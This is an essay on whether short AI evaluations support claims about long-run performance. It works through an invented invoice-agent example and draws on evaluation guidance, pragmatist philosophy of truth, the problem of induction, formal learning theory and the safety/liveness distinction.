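# Whether short evaluations justify claims about how a system performs over the long run

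## The step from a test result to a claim about the long run

People who evaluate AI systems run them on a limited set of tasks for a limited time. Developers, buyers and regulators then use the results to say that a system works, usually meaning that it will keep working through months or years of use that nobody has yet observed. Whether this inference is sound depends on assumptions that mostly go unstated. Researchers in medicine, software engineering and road safety face the same problem, and they worked out some of the theory before AI evaluators did.

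In a fictitious case, a small company buys an AI agent to handle its invoices. Before using it, the owner tests it on 200 separate tasks, each of which involves reading an invoice, matching it to an order, entering it in the ledger and scheduling the payment. The agent completes 190 of them. In the other ten, it gets stuck or makes a mistake that a bookkeeper can fix in a minute. It makes no serious errors, such as paying a fraudster or wiping records. The owner concludes that the agent can run the accounts for a year, at 100 tasks a day.

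The test amounts to two days' work. A year without days off comes to 36,500 tasks, about 180 times as many as in the test. If the agent keeps up its 95% score all year, it will fail on roughly 1,825 of them, or five a day.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, adds that an agent decides for itself how to do the task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. The owner's 200 tasks are a small private benchmark. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the owner ran one trial per task.

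Deployment means real use of a system by its intended users, outside the test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, so a pilot month with real invoices would count. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, which was 200 trials in the invoice test. Other fields count exposure in miles or hours. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

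A short-horizon evaluation is a test whose tasks, number of trials or duration are small compared with the intended use. A long-run claim is a statement about performance over far more time, uses or steps than anyone tested.

### What "long" can mean

"Long run" has three senses, and people often switch between them. It can mean more uses, as when the agent handles 36,500 invoices instead of 200. It can mean longer tasks, as when the agent closes the whole year's books. It can also mean more calendar time, as when the agent is still running next December.

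METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes long tasks from short tasks repeated many times. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share out the problems and work in parallel. Long tasks can't be split up this way. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

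By this standard, the owner's 36,500 invoices are many short tasks. Closing the year's books is a long task, since the December balance depends on entries going back to January. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes an existing benchmark for this task, AccountingBench, in which models close a real software company's books over a year of its financial data.

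Calendar time is also distinct from the number of uses. If the company ran enough copies of the agent side by side, it could process 36,500 invoices in a weekend. That would match the year's number of uses but cover only two days, in which probably no tax rate changed and no supplier switched banks. Conversely, an agent that files one tax return a year is used only ten times in a decade.

METR's best-known measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. According to METR, the figure measures how hard a task is, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can be left alone for a working day. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) also warns against delegating every task shorter than a model's 50%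 horizon, since some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### What the claim can be about

The owner's conclusion also doesn't specify what is supposed to hold for a year. It might be an average success rate, the absence of a grave failure, or a lasting benefit to the company, and a system can achieve any one of these without the others.

Of the claims about the long run, one about average performance looks closest to the test result, but the score can be used to answer two different questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the institute's statistical guidance from February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the particular questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to allow for chance in which questions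 were included. The score of 190 out of 200 therefore depends partly on the questions, though it can look like a fact about the agent alone. The owner cares about next month's invoices, so generalized accuracy is the relevant measure.

An average also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that of two systems with the same accuracy, one may fail on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks and the other on different tasks each time, a difference that matters a good deal to users. If all ten failures were invoices in foreign currency, the owner could send those to a bookkeeper and let the agent do the rest, but this wouldn't work if any invoice could fail. One trial per task cannot distinguish the two cases. Real agents seem to show both patterns. On tasks that take a human expert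 between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A claim that a system will avoid grave failures is different from a claim about its accuracy, because an accuracy score gives a misspelt supplier name and a payment to a criminal the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. They call violations a "tail phenomenon", meaning that the harm is concentrated in rare, extreme cases, and they worry that averaging would make an agent look too safe if it behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. At 100 tasks a day, such an agent would cause about one catastrophe daily.

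Engineers define reliability as the ability to perform as required, "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Princeton University quotes this standard definition from the international standards body ISO. A claim of reliability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the interval and the conditions. The owner has specified an interval, one year, but no conditions.

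A lasting benefit is harder to infer from a test than either of these, because it depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Suppose the agent stays at 95% all year and never does anything seriously wrong. The company could still be worse off if finding the day's five bad entries among a hundred takes staff longer than doing the books themselves. METR similarly argues that a more capable AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

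### The inference written out

The owner observes that the agent completed 190 of 200 tasks and made no serious error, and concludes that it can run the accounts for a year. This inference requires five premises.

1. The test tasks measure success in real use.
2. There were enough trials to rule out the failures that matter.
3. Success on short tasks adds up to success on long ones.
4. Early outcomes track later ones.
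5. The system in use remains the one that was tested.

Whether the test tasks measure success in real use depends on how the owner chose and marked them. If a task counted as complete whenever the ledger entry matched an answer key, the score measures data entry, but running the accounts also involves disputing duplicate bills with suppliers. Evaluators discuss this in terms of construct validity (the degree to which a score measures the property people take it to measure) and external validity (the degree to which a result holds for other cases, people and settings).

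The premise about trials depends on how much opportunity a trial gives for errors to appear. The owner has some data on minor slips, since ten occurred. No grave errors occurred, and the value of that result depends on how rare they would have to be for the owner to accept the risk.

In the test, each invoice was independent of the others. Over a year, an entry made in March feeds into the quarterly tax return, which feeds into the annual accounts. Whether success on short tasks predicts success over the year therefore depends on whether errors carry into later work, whether the agent notices and repairs them, and whether the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) stays constant.

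The test measured only early outcomes, because the owner judged each ledger entry within minutes of the agent making it. The company wants a clean audit and correct tax bills, which come months later. The fourth premise links the early scores to those later results. It can be false even if every score in the test was accurate, because an entry that looks right in the ledger may turn out at audit to rest on a misread contract.

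The system may change after the test if the vendor replaces the model underneath the agent or the company connects the agent to a different bank. The work can also change, even if nobody touches the software. A new type of invoice, for example, produces a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases evaluators tested and the cases the system handles in use. Rao and colleagues treat whether a system continues to work as intended as a question for monitoring after release, because evaluators run most pre-release tests in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

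If a premise is false, the agent might still run the accounts perfectly well for a year, but the test would no longer give the owner a reason to expect it. The premises also need different evidence, and strong support for one may not help with another. For example, testing the agent on ten thousand more invoices of the same sort would directly address the number of trials, but the owner would learn almost nothing from it about December's audit.

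### How the wording sets the burden of evidence

Not every claim needs all five premises. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) suggests that policymakers ask anyone who advertises a system's abilities what exactly the claim is, what was tested, and whether the two match. In the brief's example, a model's accuracy at arithmetic may support the claim that it can serve as a calculator, but is unlikely to support the claim that it is intelligent.

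*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the brief, argues that a claim requires more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. It gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a modest step, since the olympiad problems often use techniques from the same level of mathematics. Inferring that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much larger step, because such reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and olympiad scores give almost no evidence of these.

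Their examples are mostly about inferring a general ability from one kind of question. The same rule applies to inferring long-run performance from a short test. The owner might make the following five claims based on the same 200 tasks.

| Wording of the claim | What it adds to the test record | Premises it chiefly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "It completed 190 of the 200 test tasks." | Nothing | None |
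| "It will complete about 95% of next week's invoices." | New invoices, soon after the test | Test tasks measure real use |
| "It will make no grave error this year." | 36,500 trials and a year of possible changes | Test tasks measure real use; enough trials; system stays the same |
| "It can close the books at the end of the year." | One long task with many dependent steps | Test tasks measure real use; short successes add up; system stays the same |
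| "A year from now the company will be better off for having it." | An outcome that the test did not measure | All five |

"It can run the accounts for a year" could mean any of the last three, and the owner probably means all of them at once. An owner who notices this can extend the test or narrow the claim. Narrowing the claim is much easier, and it doesn't imply that the test was bad, because the same 200 invoices can be good evidence about next week but poor evidence about next year. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against discarding a measurement because it fails to support the broadest claim made about it. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

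The evidence a claim needs also depends on what is at stake. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend requiring more evidence when the possible harm is graver, so the same claim and the same evaluation may justify going ahead in one setting and holding back in another. In an example from Princeton University that is close to the owner's case, an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person who stays in charge but not to work alone. If a bookkeeper reviews each payment before it goes out, the owner doesn't need the test to support much. Without the bookkeeper, the owner relies entirely on the claim that the agent makes no grave errors.

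Most people would say only that the agent works, without specifying a time period, the conditions or a tolerable failure rate. Stanford HAI's first question can't be answered until they specify all three.

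## What pragmatists mean by saying that something works

The pragmatists, a school of philosophers active in the United States from the 1870s, took saying that something works to be a claim about the long run. They asked what practical difference it makes whether an idea is true. Part of their answer was that true ideas work, and that an idea that has worked so far may still stop working. An idea works, in their sense, if acting on it keeps succeeding as experience goes on. On a strict reading, the owner of the invoice agent can't say that it works after two days of testing, or after any longer period, because it could still fail later.

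According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), Charles Sanders Peirce first proposed a pragmatic theory of truth, William James made it popular, and John Dewey later restated it in terms of what an inquiry entitles people to assert. Their ideas of the long run differed in ways that matter to anyone who has to decide from a short record.

### Expedient in the long run

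The best-known version is James's *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, the sixth lecture in his book *Pragmatism* (1907). He starts from the dictionary definition of truth as the agreement of our ideas with reality, which he and his opponents both accept, but it is hard to say what "agreement" means. Someone who shuts their eyes and thinks of the clock on the wall may copy its dial fairly well, but most people's idea of the works inside hardly copies anything. James therefore takes agreement to mean guidance. A man lost and starving in the woods sees what looks like a cow-path and thinks of a house at the end of it. If he follows the path and finds the house, he has verified his idea.

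James concludes that the true "is only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He means expedient "in the long run and on the whole", because an idea that fits all the experience in sight won't necessarily fit what comes later.

1. An idea is true if it agrees with reality, and it agrees with reality if it guides us successfully through experience.
2. There is always more experience to come.
3. An idea that fits all experience so far may fail to fit later experience.
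4. So success up to now does not make an idea true. Only success over the whole run would.

As evidence for the third premise, James lists Ptolemaic astronomy (in which the sun and planets circle the earth), Euclidean space, Aristotelian logic and scholastic metaphysics. All four served people well for centuries before experience "boiled over" their limits. James defines absolute truth as what no later experience will ever alter, and he treats it as an ideal that nobody has reached.

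The words "on the whole" mean that an idea must also work broadly. James wants a theory to lead to something people can observe and check exactly, and to disturb their earlier beliefs as little as possible. An idea that predicts one thing well but conflicts with everything else we know therefore does not yet work.

His critics attacked the first premise. The third is much harder to deny because it is only the claim that later failure is possible, which a single example can establish.

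### Truth on credit

James also explains why people can usually trust ideas that they haven't checked. Nobody in his audience has seen the works of the clock on the wall, yet everyone takes it for a clock, and he uses it to time his lecture. He counts this belief as good enough as long as relying on it leads to no frustration or contradiction. He thinks that for every belief someone has fully verified, there are a million that people rely on in this way.

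William James says that truth lives "for the most part on a credit system". Beliefs pass from person to person, as banknotes do, so long as nobody refuses them. But just as a currency needs cash behind it, beliefs held on credit depend on somebody having checked something directly.

James's other reason for waiving verification is that things exist "in kinds and not singly". Once people have verified an idea about one specimen, they feel free to apply it to the others. He says that someone who recognises what kind of thing they are dealing with and acts without checking will be right in "ninety-nine out of a hundred emergencies". This is a pragmatist justification for sampling, and the owner of the invoice agent relies on it when treating 200 invoices as representative of the next 36,500.

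The licence assumes that somebody verified the first specimen properly, that the untested cases resemble it in the respect that matters, and that people can tell whether they do. James comes close to this point when he discusses mathematics, where a general truth holds for everything of its kind. If it seems to fail for some real object, he says, we conclude that we put the object in the wrong class, but we reach that conclusion only after the failure. Credit also assumes that somebody would notice trouble, since a forged banknote passes as easily as a good one until someone looks at it closely.

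Finally, the specimen has to stay the same. Suppose James's clock loses a minute a day. During an hour's lecture it would fall two and a half seconds behind, which nobody in the room would notice, but after a year without correction it would be about six hours slow. James's ninety-nine in a hundred is only a figure of speech, since he counted nothing.

Peirce, a scientist as well as a logician, was stricter about samples. In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), he warned that people who calculate chances must make sure that the cases are independent, meaning that no law governs how they recur, and that knowing of no such law isn't enough. An earlier essay of his, reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), describes a friend who counted the spades in 165 hands of whist. Peirce calculated that 85 of the hands should have held three or four spades, but the friend found 94, and Peirce attributed the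 difference to poor shuffling. That conclusion was hasty, because well-shuffled cards would produce 94 or more such hands roughly one time in seven. The record was too short to show that anything was wrong with the shuffling.

### Peirce's endless run

Peirce tied both truth and probability to the long run. In his 1878 essay "How to Make Our Ideas Clear", he defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light, which some investigators worked out from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and others from experiments on earth. Their results might differ at first, but he expected them to converge as each investigator improved their method.

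This process has no set end date. Peirce accepted that human perversity might lead everyone to believe an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. He held that the proposition would still not be true, because investigation carried far enough would lead to a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he later spoke less of fate and more of an ideal limit towards which endless inquiry would tend.

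James, in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), similarly defined absolute truth as an ideal set of formulations on which opinions can be expected to converge in the long run. Asked why anyone should expect this, he answered that it was a simple induction from the past. This answer is weak because he was using a finite record of agreement to support a claim about an unlimited future, the kind of step his own argument had put in doubt. Formal learning theory and Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction are later attempts to say what such a step can achieve.

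Peirce's account of probability also depends on an endless series. He defined the probability of a type of inference as the proportion of cases in which it leads to a true conclusion. This proportion may vary considerably over the first ten or hundred cases, but it settles towards a fixed limit over thousands and millions. In 1903 Peirce specified that "by a long run we must understand an endless run", since no finite number of throws of a die is certain to show the right proportion.

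Peirce also noticed that proportions in an endless series depend on the order of its members. In the usual order, one whole number in three is divisible by three. He rearranged the same numbers as 1, 3, 2, 6, 9, 4, 12, 5, 15, 18 and so on, and in this order three out of every five are divisible by three. So a claim about a long-run rate has to specify the order of the cases as well as which cases are included.

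### One draw from a pack of cards

If probability is a proportion in a long series, it's unclear how it applies to a single decision. Peirce illustrated the problem with a man who must choose one of two packs and draw a single card from it. One pack has twenty-five red cards and one black, and the other has twenty-five black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery.

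In the long run, the mostly red pack gives a red card about 96% of the time (25 draws in 26), and the other pack about 4% of the time. Peirce agrees that it would be "folly to deny" that the man should choose the mostly red pack. But the man will draw only once, so there is no long run. Peirce thinks that having chosen reasonably would be no consolation if he drew the black card, and that he could regard a red card only as a happy accident.

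Drawing more often would not be enough for the man either. A person takes only a finite number of risks in a lifetime, and nobody can be certain that the average result will match the probabilities. Peirce therefore holds that a lifetime of risks differs from the single draw only in degree.

Peirce answers that the man must not think only of himself. If 26,000 people had to make the same choice, about 25,000 would draw red if they all chose the mostly red pack, but only about 1,000 would if they all chose the other. Someone who cared equally about all of them would have a clear reason to choose the mostly red pack, and the man can reason as that person would, even if he isn't so generous himself. The community he considers can't have a limit, because any finite group faces the same difficulty as a single person. Peirce says it must extend "beyond this geological epoch".

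Peirce thinks that logic requires three sentiments: interest in an indefinite community, recognition that this interest could become supreme, and hope that intellectual activity will continue without limit. He admits there is no reason to believe the human race will last forever, but thinks nothing in the facts forbids the hope.

Peirce's argument works better for a company that sells the same agent to 26,000 firms than for the owner of one of those firms. The company faces a long series of cases and can count them. The owner faces no such series, and Peirce hasn't explained why someone who cares only about one firm should reason like someone who cares about them all. A natural reply is that 96% measures how strongly the evidence supports expecting red on this particular draw. That would justify the choice directly, but it means giving up the definition of probability as a long-run proportion.

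In *Lowell Lecture VI*, Peirce imagined a woman who is afraid to board a steamer. He thought it a good argument to tell her that only one passage in thousands seriously harms a passenger. But he called it a "serious error of logic" to tell her that the doctrine of chances can be used to decide what is wise in an individual case.

### Whether everything must fail eventually

While discussing the card problem, Peirce also claimed that every gambler who plays long enough must be ruined, and that the same is true of every insurance company. If this were a law of chance, no system could keep working forever, which would settle many questions about the long run.

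Peirce's example is the martingale, a betting system in which the gambler stakes $1 and doubles the stake after every loss, so that the first win leaves him $1 ahead however many bets he has lost. A gambler with $127 can afford seven losing bets in a row (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127). If each round ends with a win or a seventh straight loss, a fair coin will ruin him in one round out of 128 on average. His chance of winning 127 rounds before this happens, and so doubling his money, is (127/128)¹²⁷, or about 37%. Peirce was therefore right, with these figures, that the fatal run would probably come before the gambler had won as much as he started with.

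The claim about everyone else needs a more general calculation. Let h₁ be the hazard rate (here, the chance of ruin) in the first period, h₂ the hazard rate in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving n periods is

Sₙ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

Peirce's claim holds when the hazard rate is a constant h above zero, because the chance of surviving n periods is then (1 − h)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. For example, a company with a 1% chance of ruin each year has a 37% chance of lasting one century and a 0.7% chance of lasting five centuries.

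If the hazard rate falls over time, the chance of surviving indefinitely depends on how fast it falls. With hazard rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n periods is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero even though each period is safer than the one before. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which never drops below one half. The results differ because the first rates add up without limit, while the second add up to about 0.64.

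If no single period makes ruin certain, there is some chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum of the hazard rates is finite. Because 1 − h is never greater than e⁻ʰ, the chance of surviving n periods, Sₙ, is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n hazard rates, so it goes to zero if the full sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazard rates after some date add up to less than one. The chance of ruin after that date is no greater than their total, which leaves some chance of surviving forever.

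A gambler with the odds in his favour can meet this condition. Suppose he stakes $1 at a time and wins each bet with probability p, where p is more than one half. Let r be the chance that his fortune ever falls $1 below its present level. This happens if he loses the next bet, or if he wins it and his fortune later falls by $2, so r = (1 − p) + pr². The solutions are 1 and (1 − p)/p, and the second is correct when the odds favour him. If he starts with $100, his fortune has to fall by $1 a hundred times for him to lose it all, so the chance of that is r¹⁰⁰, or about 2% if he wins 51% of his bets. As his fortune grows, he becomes less likely ever to lose it all.

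In *Peirce, Gambling, and Insurance*, Ullian (1962) concluded that the most plausible interpretation of the passage commits Peirce to a mathematically false claim. Peirce had foreseen that an actuary might object that an insurance company can expect to make money. He replied that calculations of expected profit ignore the possibility of ruin, which is a fair criticism but doesn't show that ruin is certain.

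His claim is stronger when something stops the hazard rate from falling. For example, an insurer that pays out its whole surplus every year starts each year with the same reserve, and some disasters could bankrupt a company of any size. Whether a particular company or machine must eventually fail therefore depends on how its hazard rate behaves, which probability theory alone isn't enough to determine.

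### Dewey and finished inquiry

By 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey had largely stopped using the words "truth" and "knowledge" and described the goal of inquiry as "warranted assertibility". On this view, people may assert a claim once a competent inquiry has led them to it. While they are still testing it, Dewey regarded it as a working proposal that might be relevant or irrelevant but was not yet true or false.

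He counted cooking and repairing small engines as inquiry. A mechanic who changes a part, runs the engine under load and hears no misfire may say she has fixed the engine. If it stalls a month later, she will have to take the claim back, but she had a warrant for it when she made it.

Dewey's view suits anyone who has to decide on a short record, because the warrant is available on the day the inquiry ends. But not every short test is sufficient. Dewey meant beliefs reached by the best technique of inquiry available in the field, so a mechanic who only listened to the engine idle would have much less right to her claim. A warranted claim can also fail later. The logician W. V. Quine complained that Dewey chose to avoid the idea of truth and "limp along with warranted belief".

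### Useful falsehoods and a test that never ends

James never says how long the long run is, and G. E. Moore, a British philosopher, used this against him. According to *The Cambridge Companion to William James*, Moore began his 1908 address to the Aristotelian Society by gathering evidence that James meant to equate true ideas with verifiable ones and with useful ones. Moore argued that if "useful" means useful in the long run, a false idea need only stop being useful some day, and could be useful repeatedly for an indefinitely long time before that. James could reply that he meant the long run as an ideal rather than a time limit, and Peirce had at least specified its length by calling it endless. Neither answer gives a date by which a false idea must have failed.

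Moore's main objection to James was that an idea can be useful without being true. If a man misses his train because he believes his slow watch is right, and the train then crashes, his false belief has saved him. Appealing to the long run helps James answer this, because a man who keeps trusting a slow watch will miss many trains that don't crash. But that answer replaces the man's belief about one morning with a general habit of trusting the watch.

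Many beliefs have no such run. Moore's example is his true belief that a certain book was on a certain shelf at about 10.15 on the evening of 21 December 1907. The belief helped him find the book and never came up again. We can judge a habit or a policy by a long-run standard, but, as with the single card, we can apply that standard to a single belief only after deciding which series the belief belongs to.

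Bertrand Russell's *Philosophical Essays* (1910) traces the problem to an ambiguity in "working". A scientific hypothesis works if all its verifiable consequences are true. The law of gravitation works because the planets appear where astronomers calculate they will, and it would still work if it didn't help sailors or comfort anyone. Russell accuses the pragmatists of shifting from this sense to one in which a belief works if it brings any kind of satisfaction.

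He finds a similar mistake in their use of "meaning". A cloud means rain because the two are causally connected, whereas the French word *pluie* means rain because French speakers use it to talk about rain. People may call a belief true because it furthers their purposes, but this would be a causal connection, like the one between clouds and rain. It doesn't follow that they use "true" to say that a belief furthers their purposes.

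James replied that good consequences were the motive, often an unconscious one, for calling beliefs true. He said he had never proposed them as the usual sign by which people recognise truth. He also insisted that if someone truly says a thing exists, the thing must exist. In countless cases, he wrote, its existence is the only reason the idea works.

This answers the charge that believing something useful makes it true. It also brings James closer to Russell than he admitted. If the man in the woods succeeds because the house exists, his success looks more like evidence that his idea was true than like what made it true. James thought most of the remaining disagreement was about how to use the word "true".

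Russell never accepted this, and in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) he still defended his paraphrase of James, that a truth is "anything which it pays to believe". The *Cambridge Companion* reports that such objections look devastating at first but have more recently seemed weaker. However, usefulness fails as a strict definition of truth on Moore's and Russell's examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely agrees. Many later pragmatists have stopped trying to define truth and ask instead what people commit themselves to when they call something true.

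There is also a practical objection to the view that true beliefs are those that would survive indefinite inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Cheryl Misak, who accepts that, on this view, nobody is ever in a position to judge that a belief is true. A test that never ends can't guide a decision that somebody has to make now. James answers that we must live by the truth we can get today and be "ready tomorrow to call it falsehood". Dewey answers that a finished inquiry is warrant enough. Both answers are sensible, but they let people act without waiting for the long run, which leaves the endless test only as a reason to stay open to correction.

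### Judging a tool

A theory of truth explains what makes a belief true, while a standard for a tool explains when someone may rely on it for a given purpose. Moore's and Russell's examples are objections to the theory of truth. They do little to undermine the standard, because a tool such as a clock is neither true nor false. Calling a clock useful means only that it serves its purpose, such as getting people to their trains on time.

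James's central point, that something can succeed in all experience so far and still fail later, doesn't depend on his theory of truth. Russell says much the same about working hypotheses, which may explain every known fact until a new one upsets them, so prudent people accept them only provisionally. He approves of much of the pragmatic method but rejects the pragmatic theory of truth. James's case for trusting untested specimens also holds without that theory, as long as they really are of the same kind as the tested ones.

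Most tools do not have to work indefinitely to count as working, because their jobs usually end. James required an indefinite run because he was asking what would make an idea absolutely true, and an idea that later experience overturns was never true in that sense. A clock that keeps time until the end of a lecture has done what the lecturer wanted, even if it stops that night. Similarly, if the owner claims that the agent can run the accounts for a year, the owner can check after a year whether it did. Only a claim that the agent will always work would require an indefinite run. But the owner has to decide whether to use the agent at the start of the year, with only 200 invoices to go on.

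## What a finite record can prove about an unlimited future

The invoice agent completed 200 tasks without a serious error, and its owner expects this to continue. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume concluded that no argument could justify such an expectation. Henderson presents Hume's reasoning as a dilemma in *The Problem of Induction*.

Anyone who infers from past cases to new ones assumes that the new cases will resemble the old. Pure reasoning can't establish this, because, as Hume put it, it "implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience can't establish it either, because every argument from experience already relies on it. The owner can't support the assumption by pointing out that most agents that passed such tests went on working, because applying that record to a new agent already assumes that it will resemble the earlier ones.

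Hume thought that people infer the future from the past out of habit rather than reason, and that they can't help doing so. But habit doesn't explain why we should extend some patterns into the future and not others.

### "Works" and "works until March"

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but under the first claim an emerald dug up after t will be green, and under the second it will be blue.

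A test record can fit claims that disagree about the future. If an agent makes no serious errors in January, its record fits both the claim that it never makes them and the claim that it makes none before 1 March and many afterwards. Another ten thousand tasks without a serious error in February wouldn't help the owner choose between the two. The second claim can easily be true of software. If someone typed the current tax rate into the agent's instructions and the rate changes on 1 March, every tax payment after that will be wrong.

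The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives Goodman's reply to the objection that "grue" should be rejected because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

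Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have already used in many generalisations they relied on. Paul Teller objected that under this policy "Science could never confirm anything new". The policy also doesn't protect the owner from the tax rate, because "works" is a much more familiar description than "works until March".

### Sorting claims by what could settle them

Some claims about the future are easier to settle than others. Formal learning theory studies which questions an inquirer can answer from observations, and how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) starts with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether they are all black.

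A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, a finite number of observations will eventually prove it. It is refutable if, whenever it is false, a finite number of observations will eventually disprove it. If every raven is eventually observed, "all ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, because one white raven disproves it but no finite number of black ones proves it. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable. A claim that is both verifiable and refutable is decidable.

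Claims about the agent can be sorted in the same way.

| Claim about the agent | Can a finite record prove it if it is true? | Can a finite record refute it if it is false? | What more testing can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It never makes a serious error." | No | Yes, with one serious error | Refute it, or leave it standing |
| "It will some day make a serious error." | Yes, with one serious error | No | Prove it, or leave it open |
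| "It makes only finitely many serious errors." | No | No | Let a method settle on it in the limit, if it is true |
| "It succeeds at least 95% of the time in the long run." | No | No | Support or undermine it, given statistical assumptions |
| "It fails at most 500 of the next 10,000 tasks." | Yes | Yes | Decide it by the 10,000th task |

An owner who believes from the start that the agent never makes a serious error, and drops the belief at the first one, will end up with the right answer either way. If the agent is free of serious errors, an owner who refuses to go beyond the evidence will never reach that answer. However, the first owner never learns that the belief is final. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, describes this as possessing the truth without being certain of it. He traces the idea to Peirce's endless inquiry and to James's remark that "no bell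 tolls" when science has found the right answer.

The claim that the agent makes only finitely many serious errors means that the errors eventually stop, however late that may be. An agent that made fifty in its first week may never make another, and one that made none in its first year may be about to start an endless series. No finite record can rule out either possibility.

In a similar example from the Encyclopedia, an inquirer knows that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either colour could be the exception. The same will be true after any later count, so waiting for a refutation is useless. Instead, the inquirer can switch hypotheses whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. After the last exception appears, the share of the common colour rises towards 100%, and the inquirer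 eventually stops switching.

The owner could try something similar by saying "the errors are over" after each clean task and "the errors will never end" after each serious error. If there are finitely many errors, every answer after the last error will be the same and will be right.

But no method can guarantee that the owner settles on the right answer both when the errors eventually end and when they never do. An adversary who controls the agent could keep it working without errors until the owner says that the errors are over, which the owner must eventually say in case it is true. The adversary could then make the agent fail until the owner says that the errors will never end, let it work without errors again, and so on. The agent would make infinitely many errors, and the owner would never settle on an answer. The swan-watcher can settle on the right answer only by knowing in advance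 that one of the colours will run out.

A long-run success rate is a limit, the value that the proportion of successes approaches as the tasks go on. After 190 successes in 200 tasks, suppose the agent succeeds at a rate r over the next m tasks. The overall proportion is then

(190 + rm) / (200 + m),

which approaches r as m grows. The first 200 results make no difference to the limit, and neither would the first 200 million. There may not even be a limit. If the agent succeeds on one task, fails on the next two, succeeds on the next four, fails on the next eight and keeps doubling, the proportion of successes swings between one third and about two thirds forever.

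Statisticians make progress by assuming that the results form a random sample, meaning that they are independent and the chance of success stays the same. Under that assumption, the chance that a well-designed test gives the right answer approaches 100% as the sample grows. This is still not proof, since a coin that lands heads 90% of the time could land tails a million times in a row. The improvement may not be steady. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Konstantin Genin showing that, with some common methods, the chance of reaching the right answer can fall as the sample grows.

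The claim that the system will succeed on at least 9,500 of the next 10,000 tasks can be settled without that assumption. The 9,500th success proves it, the 501st failure refutes it, and one of these must happen by the last task.

### Adding a deadline

Computer scientists make a related distinction between a program's safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, and its liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) credits Leslie Lamport with first describing the distinction in 1977. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates it with traffic lights. The safety property is that crossing roads never have a green light at once, and the liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green. A driver who has waited a long time at a red light can't tell whether it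 is slow or broken.

Alpern and Schneider make this exact by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

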